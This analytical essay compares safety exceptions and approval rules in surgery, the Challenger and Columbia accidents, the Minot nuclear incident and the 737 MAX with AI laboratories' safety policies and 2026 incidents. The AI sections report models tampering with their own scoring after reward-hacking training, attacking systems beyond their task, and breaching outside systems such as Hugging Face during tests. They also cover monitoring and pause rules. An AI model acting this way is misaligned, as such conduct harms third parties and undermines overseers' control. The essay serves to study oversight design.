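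Observing teams directly avoids this problem. Russ, Rout and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room*, sent observers to five hospitals in England, where the checklist was also compulsory. On average, teams went through about two-thirds of the items. Team members were missing in more than 40% of cases, and in more than 70% the team did not pause or focus on the checks. These findings make Leape's explanation much easier to believe, although the hospitals were not in Ontario.

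A better-designed trial supports the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The checklist probably helps teams that carry it out. But a patient in Ontario was hardly better off if staff merely ticked it off than if the checklist was poor, and a company that orders its engineers to follow a procedure risks the same result.

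### A wait and a limit for the billing company

Suppose the billing company has two rules. Any request for administrator rights must wait an hour, and the old version stays up if the records are not ready by six. When the agent makes its request at 6:40, the second rule already requires the team to leave the old version up. But only one step remains, and the team, like a pilot with the runway in sight, will feel sure that it can finish safely.

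If the release manager can shorten the wait or change the limit, both safeguards will fail under the deadline pressure they were written for. Real emergencies need an exception, so the company could let a security manager with no stake in the release decide when to grant one. The same wait must also apply to every other way of getting the same rights. Otherwise somebody will use a role that has no delay, much as a gun buyer near a state border can cross it to avoid a waiting period.

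During the hour, one named person should examine the request and the record of what the agent has done so far. If nobody has done this by the end of the hour, the request should stay blocked. Granting the rights automatically at that point would repeat the weakness of the federal gun check.

The billing company should not rely on its engineers to report whether they followed the rules, as Ontario's hospitals did when they reported on themselves. Airlines can measure how often crews ignore the limits because recorders on the aircraft store the speed, height and rate of descent of each approach. Similarly, the company's access system can record when a request arrived, when someone granted it and whether anyone opened the agent's log in between. The company should also count the releases that went past the limit and turned out well, because there will be many more of these than failures and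 they will not appear in any incident report.

Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around instead of landing. A similar promise would mean little to the engineer if she had to explain a missed release on Friday morning, but a colleague who broke the limit without causing problems didn't have to explain anything. The company could instead let anyone restore the old version without giving a reason, and require a written explanation from anyone who goes ahead after six, even if the release succeeds.

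## Accident investigations: exceptions granted before a deadline

People seldom review exceptions that turn out well. After a disaster, though, investigators can question everyone involved and reconstruct a decision almost minute by minute. Their reports are the most detailed evidence of how people set aside a safety limit when a deadline is close.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

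The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch. High winds had stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about 2:30 p.m. on the 27th, Thiokol's engineers learned that a very cold night was coming. The O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) on an earlier flight, and forecasters expected the air to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. They had a few hours to make their case, and some of the charts they sent to NASA were handwritten.

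In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme and signed its flight approvals, supported him. Their advice should have been enough to stop the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

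Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, disputed the engineers' reasoning because soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so temperature did not clearly explain the damage. He also complained, though perhaps only to the people in the room with him, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch, and that the limit might ground the shuttle until April.

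Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion lasted about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Four executives then made the decision. One of them, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Lund changed his position. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

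Lund had been useful as a second approver because he judged the question as an engineer. Once he judged it as a manager, Thiokol had four managers and no engineer making the decision. The half-hour wait produced some evidence. Mason recalled discussing tests in which badly cut O-rings still sealed. But the executives knew which answer their customer wanted, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging. Witnesses disagreed about how direct the urging was. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this.

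Formally, the launch needed no exception, because NASA had no temperature limit for the joints. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his level and did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about it. He did phone Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, as a written launch guideline required, to discuss rough seas in which NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes.

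NASA did have an older launch constraint that concerned the O-rings. Under Marshall's guidelines, which the Rogers Commission discussed at a hearing, an unsolved problem with a critical part barred launch. After an O-ring in another booster joint eroded in 1985, Mulloy imposed such a constraint on later flights, then waived it six times in a row. Aldrich and the other senior officials knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule, so the constraint he could waive made his own job harder.

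### Proving that something is unsafe

Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that he had instead tried that evening to prove they would not work, and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Boisjoly described the same change.

The reversal mattered so much because the evidence was too thin to prove either side's case, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but this did not show that the launch was safe, because the chance of failure could still be as high as 12% per flight (the upper limit at 95% confidence) and none of those flights had been as cold. Boisjoly could not show that the launch was unsafe, because he had no measurements of how much the cold raised the chance of failure.

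Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, noted that a proof that the joints would fail would have been wrong, because only one of the six joints of that type on Challenger's boosters failed.

Strictly requiring proof of safety would have grounded the shuttle in any weather, since 24 flights could not rule out a risk that no airline would accept. Thiokol's engineers made the more practical request that NASA launch only in conditions that earlier flights had survived. NASA could have checked that limit by measuring the temperature.

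The engineer at the billing company cannot prove at twenty to seven that administrator rights would lead to harm, and her colleagues probably cannot prove that the rights are safe. The company could decide in advance which side has to prove its case, as OpenAI has done with a rule that requires those who want to continue to show that it is safe. It could also define narrowly what counts as proof, for example a successful rehearsal with the same permissions.

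### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger commission's archives for years. In a chapter for a history published by NASA (2006), she argues that the launch decision followed from many smaller decisions made over years, most of which looked reasonable to the people who made them. She thinks the popular account, in which managers knew the danger and gave in to the schedule, is too simple.

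Vaughan calls the process the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings. When erosion first appeared, on the shuttle's second flight, engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more and approved further flights. That approval became a precedent for accepting the next case. Some flights came back undamaged, which suggested the engineers had solved the problem. When damage became common, it looked like normal behaviour for the boosters. Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen. Managers and engineers who had followed every procedure believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

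Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, explains that NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would pay for themselves. After that, NASA would delay a flight only if data clearly showed a serious threat. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. On her account, schedule pressure had therefore raised the standard of proof for a delay long before the teleconference.

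The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a few managers gave in to pressure on one night, firmer managers might have prevented the accident. If everyone's idea of acceptable damage had shifted over several years, a second approver from the same organisation would have helped little, because that person's idea would have shifted too.

The testimony gives some support to both explanations. A shared belief that erosion was tolerable helps explain why Mulloy found a 53°F limit unreasonable. It explains less well why Thiokol's executives overruled their own engineers, who no longer believed erosion was tolerable, at least in cold weather.

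### Columbia and the ownership of waivers

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. Columbia broke up, and its crew of seven died.

Foam had been damaging shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers asked for an analysis of the cause but let the next shuttle fly before the analysis was due. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. Both flights went ahead before the analysis was finished, although nobody had formally decided to make an exception.

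The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) linked decisions to grant exceptions with a launch deadline. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004 to complete the station's American core. Managers even received a screensaver that counted down to that day.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. The shuttle would have had to turn so the images could be taken, which might have prolonged the mission and delayed a later launch. Managers did not pursue the request, partly because it had not come through the proper channel. As on the eve of Challenger's launch, managers expected engineers to prove there was a danger, but this time the engineers needed the images to prove it.

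The board also examined NASA's standing waivers. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's rules required a waiver for any part that did not meet the fail-safe requirement and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. By 2003 NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. Many of these waivers were unavoidable because some parts, such as the wings, cannot have backups. But NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years, and the evidence behind them could have changed in that time.

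The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for "technical requirements and all waivers to them". Only this authority could grant a waiver, according to the text of the recommendation published by Spaceflight Now. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly before Challenger, so the reports that should have alerted Aldrich did not exist. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal.

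NASA had already received similar advice after Challenger, when the Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff at its field centres still answered to the centres' directors and got their funding from the activities they were checking.

Vaughan's NASA chapter describes a similar false start after Columbia. The agency began designing a new safety centre before the board had published its report, then discovered that the board wanted a different body. Many insiders resisted the board's proposal because it didn't fit their view of who should be accountable. NASA eventually made its chief engineer the technical authority, and later delegated much of the work to engineers at the field centres who were outside the programmes' chain of command.

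In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery, because engineers had not yet redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later. The two officials accepted that the crew could shelter there and did not appeal. They did not have the final word, but unlike the objections in 1986, theirs reached the person in charge, and he had to answer them openly.

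Discovery returned safely. Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard* counts 22 shuttle flights from 2005 to the last one in 2011, none with a major incident. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, all 22 flights would end safely about two times in three.

### Four checks at Minot

In August 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew believed all 12 missiles under the wings were unarmed, but six still had their warheads.

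The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes four groups that should each have verified what the missiles contained: the team that opened the storage shelter, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None did so properly, and nobody had asked for permission to skip a check. Their failures were not independent, because all four groups believed the missiles were unarmed and so had the same reason not to look.

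In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's investigator, Major General Douglas Raaberg, traces that belief to a schedule. Someone had replaced one set of missiles with another in the plan without making sure everyone knew. Supervisors could have caught the error at a planning meeting on 23 August, but they rushed the meeting to finish before a scheduled power cut.

Six days later, a team opened the shelter. A two-person policy required the first two people to enter together and check each missile by shining a flashlight through a small window. The armed missiles were on their way out after 22 minutes, although the check alone should have taken about 45. The policy prevented anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, but it could not guarantee that either person would check the missiles.

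While the team was at the shelter, one maintenance supervisor correctly warned a colleague in weapons handling that one set of missiles had never been prepared for the flight. The colleague promised to get back to her, then checked with the team, a second schedule and the notes on a whiteboard. All three repeated the original error, and he let the move continue. The base's munitions controllers had a database that still listed the warheads, but nobody opened it.

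The procedure had weakened gradually, as people found quicker ways to work. Crews had begun hitching up the trailer while the first check was still going on. The Air Force no longer required a signed handover, with serial numbers, each time bomber weapons changed hands. A sheet of paper had replaced the large signs and orange cones around unarmed missiles. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the contents required them to look. The Defense Science Board found that no one above the bomber wing had adequately reviewed these changes.

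Regular inspections did not detect the drift, but an unannounced test in June 2007 caught a two-person crew failing these same checks. One of the two was on the team that opened the shelter in August. This somewhat supports planting test requests among an approver's ordinary work, though it also shows that a failed test achieves little if nobody acts on it.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the missiles sat on the ground at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there made the required check and found the warheads.

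### Reviewers on the company's payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS, responding to false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

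Delegating reviews to Boeing's engineers is practical because the FAA has limited staff and the engineers know the aircraft best. But these reviewers worked for a company that was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted a particular answer. A congressional investigation published in 2020 cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding reviewers perceived undue pressure. Congress later gave the FAA more control over who may do this work.

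### The exceptions that nobody investigates

Accident reports can show how an exception happens, but not how often exceptions lead to harm. Suppose organisations override an engineer's warning 200 times, and ten of those cases end in disaster. The reports would describe only those ten, so a reader could not tell whether overriding a warning leads to disaster one time in 20 or one time in 2,000. The reports also leave out cases where an organisation refused an exception. If Thiokol had kept to its recommendation and Challenger had flown safely on a warmer day, people might have remembered the engineers as overcautious.

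Hindsight bias makes the evidence harder to judge. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing how an event turned out made people think the outcome had been more predictable. Several NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objections. They may have been sincere, but they were speaking after seven people had died, and none of them had had to decide at midnight with a working shuttle on the launch pad. Readers who know about the explosion can easily forget that soot had got past a seal at 75°F.

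Investigators' conclusions also depend on how far back they look. The Columbia board warned that investigations too often blame only the last step (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*). Raaberg found that the failures behind the Minot flight occurred within the two bomber wings, whereas the Defense Science Board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work. Both can be right, but disciplining a crew would not address the long decline in attention.

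Vaughan's explanation has a related weakness. The Columbia board found the same pattern that she had described after Challenger, but its finding is not independent confirmation, because she worked on the board's staff and largely wrote its chapter comparing the accidents. Normalised deviance is also easier to recognise after a disaster. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and engineers would have followed much the same steps in accepting a harmless one as in accepting a dangerous one.

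If a company records every exception it grants, someone outside the team can judge a random sample by what the approver knew at the time, without being told how each case turned out. At the billing company, the sample would include evenings when an agent received administrator rights and nothing went wrong.

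## Rules, holds and incidents at AI laboratories

AI laboratories also grant privileges and safety exceptions, but for models that could do far more damage than an agent on a billing system. They have to decide whether a new model may run on their own computers, whether training may continue after an alarm and whether a finished model may go on sale. The leading companies have published rules for some of these decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that the rules share, including conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and plans for updating the policy. In 2026 the companies had to apply such rules to real alarms and delays.

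### Who may accept the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This version, dated 15 April, appears to be the latest OpenAI has published, although the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, for example, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

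An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework has no separate procedure for exceptions and little need for one, because the decision-maker can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The group can contribute expertise and object in writing, but its approval is not required, and it is not independent because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair.

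The board of directors can reverse a decision, but this power helps only if the directors notice a problem and act on it. By then the model may already be in use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Preparedness Framework also recommends that several people approve changes to critical infrastructure. An engineer may therefore need a colleague's agreement to access the weights, even though the CEO can release the model without anyone's agreement. One argument for this arrangement is that a single decision-maker is clearly accountable, and that a committee with a veto could block an urgent repair as easily as a risky launch.

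The framework lets staff ask the advisory group to process a report urgently only if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, so a promised release date does not qualify.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, requires both the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the company's assessment of a risk as adequate and to approve the plans that depend on it. The officer is a staff member whose job is to carry out the policy, and so has a reason to object that the CEO may not have. However, both work for the company that wants the release.

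The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the risk report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, which holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible because that argument is easy to accept when a competitor is about to launch.

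Anthropic has to obtain outside review in only two situations. One is when a risk report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the report. The other is when the trust asks for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to or live with anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review first.

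| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The CEO or a designated person | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must agree first | Nobody | The board and the trust, if marginal risk is a major part of the case |
| Required outside review | None | For some redacted reports, or if the trust asks |
| Fast track | For urgent dangers | None |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust |

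The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves the decision to the company, without requiring outside approval. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

None of the three companies has given an outsider a general veto over releases. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to a two-person rule. Its policy requires each new risk report, due every three to six months, to discuss noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards it had described, even temporarily. NASA lacked such a requirement when more than a third of its shuttle waivers went unreviewed for ten years. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether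 it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### Limits that the company can change

A limit set in advance offers less protection if the people it restrains can rewrite it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its separate governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the board must approve them, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

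Anthropic has used this procedure often, issuing five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version, however, requires that unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

The threshold for automated AI research shows why frequent changes are hard to judge. Anthropic revised it on 2 April. Five days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concluded that the new model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In July the company revised the definition again, clarifying that a steady or slowing overall pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without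 AI.

Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications and says the threshold has been difficult to define, which is easy to believe. But as models approach the limit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is clarifying it or loosening it. An independent reviewer could apply the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results. If the results matched, the revision would matter much less.

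Anthropic made a bigger change in February. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

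OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

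Writing such conditions down beforehand is better than inventing them during a launch week. But they make a company's limit depend partly on what its least careful rival does, and the company itself judges whether the conditions are met.

Deadlines can also help safety work, because a team with a published date can cite it when a product launch competes for the same engineers. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals instead of hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), another goal is a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

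### Two people by law and by product

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require at least two people to check an AI system's remote identification of a person from their face or other biometric data before an organisation acts on it. These people must be competent, trained and authorised, and each must separately verify and confirm the identification. Lawmakers have agreed to postpone the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

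The word "separately" is important because two signatures don't prove that two people checked independently. The nurses who heard a colleague's answer before checking a dose also left two signatures. A police force could satisfy a careless auditor by having one officer suggest to another that the match is correct, and the other click to confirm. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the fields in which a false match could do some of the greatest harm.

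Two-party approval is also a commercial product, which the payments company Stripe offers for actions that AI agents take. Software can enforce the number of approvers much more reliably than a written policy can, because it blocks any payment that lacks the second approval. But the customer still chooses the second approver, who may be working on the same late project.

### A day's hold and a month's freeze

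In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before allowing widespread internal use of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. An alignment review examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. The review found no reason to hold the model back, and staff got access to the first early version on 24 February.

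Anthropic later admitted that the worst behaviours appeared only after the hold. The system card describes rare but reckless actions by early internal versions, and their rarity probably explains much of why they did not appear sooner. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and reviewers run 1,000 tasks in a day. They have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If staff then give the model 100,000 tasks, it will do it about ten times. A longer hold would help only if the reviewers ran many more tests or better ones.

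The 24-hour review may still have been worth the delay, because it could catch common problems before the model had access to anything valuable. But passing a one-day review is weak evidence about rare behaviour, so it supports limited access with close monitoring better than it supports full access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review process before internal deployment, which suggests that the review has become a regular step.

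A longer hold followed in April. It concerned the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. If a flawed environment gives a high score for cheating, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not fix problems as fast as they arrived.

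Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One team rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewards for cheating to tasks that did not work. It returned these to training only after repair, and every repaired environment needed a new certification.

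Overloaded approvers have to choose between reading faster and leaving requests unanswered. The freeze let them avoid this choice by stopping new work from arriving until the reviewers could catch up. A delay is most likely to help when specific people have something to do during it, and the freeze gave them that. The 10% figure counts only detected flaws, so it does not show how many remained.

Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company has not said how often this happened or whether the reviewers were in a hurry. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which in effect requires reviewers to have stronger justification for doing so.

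To see what such mistakes could lead to, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack systems outside its assigned task and tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Eighty bad environments are far more than the few that might slip through, so the experiment shows that the danger is real but not how much harm each wrong dismissal does. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to incidents it reported in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

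### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI received an alert about an evaluation and judged that it did not need to stop. Agents later breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* places the breach in July, during internal tests of several models' cybersecurity skills. The summary focuses on the models' behaviour and technical repairs, but the staff's earlier decision is just as instructive for designing an approval procedure.

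The agent at the billing company could not continue until the engineer said yes, whereas the evaluation would continue unless somebody said no. When work continues by default, a doubtful case goes ahead just as a harmless one does if nobody objects.

Continuing may have looked reasonable at the time. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that would be alarming anywhere else, so many alerts about it are likely to be false, and staff may have learned from experience to let the work continue. Anyone judging the decision now knows about the breach, which the staff did not know about when they made it.

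OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework had suggested a way to find out how staff would respond. Its examples of evidence that human oversight works include studies showing that people with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. The same version gave safety drills a lower priority than continuously attacking the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Because such attacks mainly test technology, a drill is a better test of whether a tired person on call will stop a valuable run. A drill could have shown before 27 June how staff treated alerts, though it might not have changed that day's decision.

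OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, in effect a standing exception, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in retrospective testing, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Anthropic had likewise switched off its models' cyber safeguards for the tests that led to its July incidents. A contractor's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one barrier, the environment's isolation from the internet.

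Both companies had good reasons to lower the safeguards. But an exception that covers a whole category of work needs to replace the protection it removes, and someone has to check each time that the replacement works. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have a monitor end any run that goes outside its permitted scope. Previously, Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations as they ran but usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

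### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines models' actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

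The rule sets a limit in advance and stops work by default when there is doubt. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a researcher can't justify continuing merely by pointing out that nobody has proved any harm. On the night before Challenger's launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers had likewise wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who favored launching.

The new rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, depending on why the staff let the evaluation continue. If they thought the alert was real but not serious, or if they were uncertain, the rule would have required a pause, because it allows an evaluation to continue only when the alert is false. If they were sure that the alert was false and had what looked like conclusive evidence, the rule would have allowed the same mistake.

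Anthropic's wrongly dismissed flags suggest that this last possibility deserves attention. Pausing a large training run is expensive, and a team that has 30 minutes to avoid the expense has an incentive to find the evidence conclusive. In its description, OpenAI also does not specify what happens if the safety team wants to pause and the research team does not. The company could require all three teams to agree before work continues, and have someone outside those teams re-examine a sample of the alerts they dismissed.

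Another delay can add to these 30 minutes, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If both periods run to their limits, an hour passes before anyone pauses the activity, which is a long time for software that can act many times a minute. People also have to carry out the pause, so the rule fails if nobody answers the page.

According to Anthropic, when its new monitor for tests detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ruins one test, which the company can usually repeat. Ending a training run that has used thousands of chips for weeks would waste far more, which may be why OpenAI gives its staff half an hour to check the most serious alerts. A short period for checking makes most sense when a needless stop would waste a lot of work and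 another hour of activity could do only limited damage. It is hard to guarantee that the damage would be limited if the model is good at hacking.

OpenAI planned a different arrangement for customers using Astra, a model it was preparing to release that summer. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user might have to review the action before the work continued. Tasks sent through the API would stop. Users may know whether an action was intended, but they are much like the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

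OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. The rule applies to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, since 7 August, to every use of Astra with tools. Before the breach, the company concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that involved tools.

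### When a model reached the Critical limit

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's most serious threshold. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

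Some training and evaluation continued because it met the new requirements, but on 18 August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The framework clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product without waiting for certainty. But when the company wrote the rule in 2025, it left the Critical standard undefined and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August 2026 it was still describing the revision as future work. It therefore had to work out what would be safe enough with a nearly finished model on hold.

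A rule to "halt until we have specified a standard" is a weaker pre-commitment than one that contains the standard. Like the "ask" rules that people wrote for an imaginary assistant, it leaves the hard choice for later. OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody in 2025 knew enough about such a model to write useful requirements, and that a detailed list might have specified the wrong protections. But it could still have decided in advance that someone other than the people preparing the release would judge the new standard.

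OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards came largely from its own tests. In one test created after the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. An independent reviewer should repeat the test, because OpenAI designed and ran it and wanted to release the model.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. It says OpenAI has not yet reached its goal of full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, and is working on a framework to formalize the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. If the documents become a condition for every run, companies will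 have to meet the same burden of proof whether or not an alarm has been raised.

### Reports of pressure and costly pauses

Employees have described safety work at OpenAI as rushed. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressured to finish safety tests for GPT-4o in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

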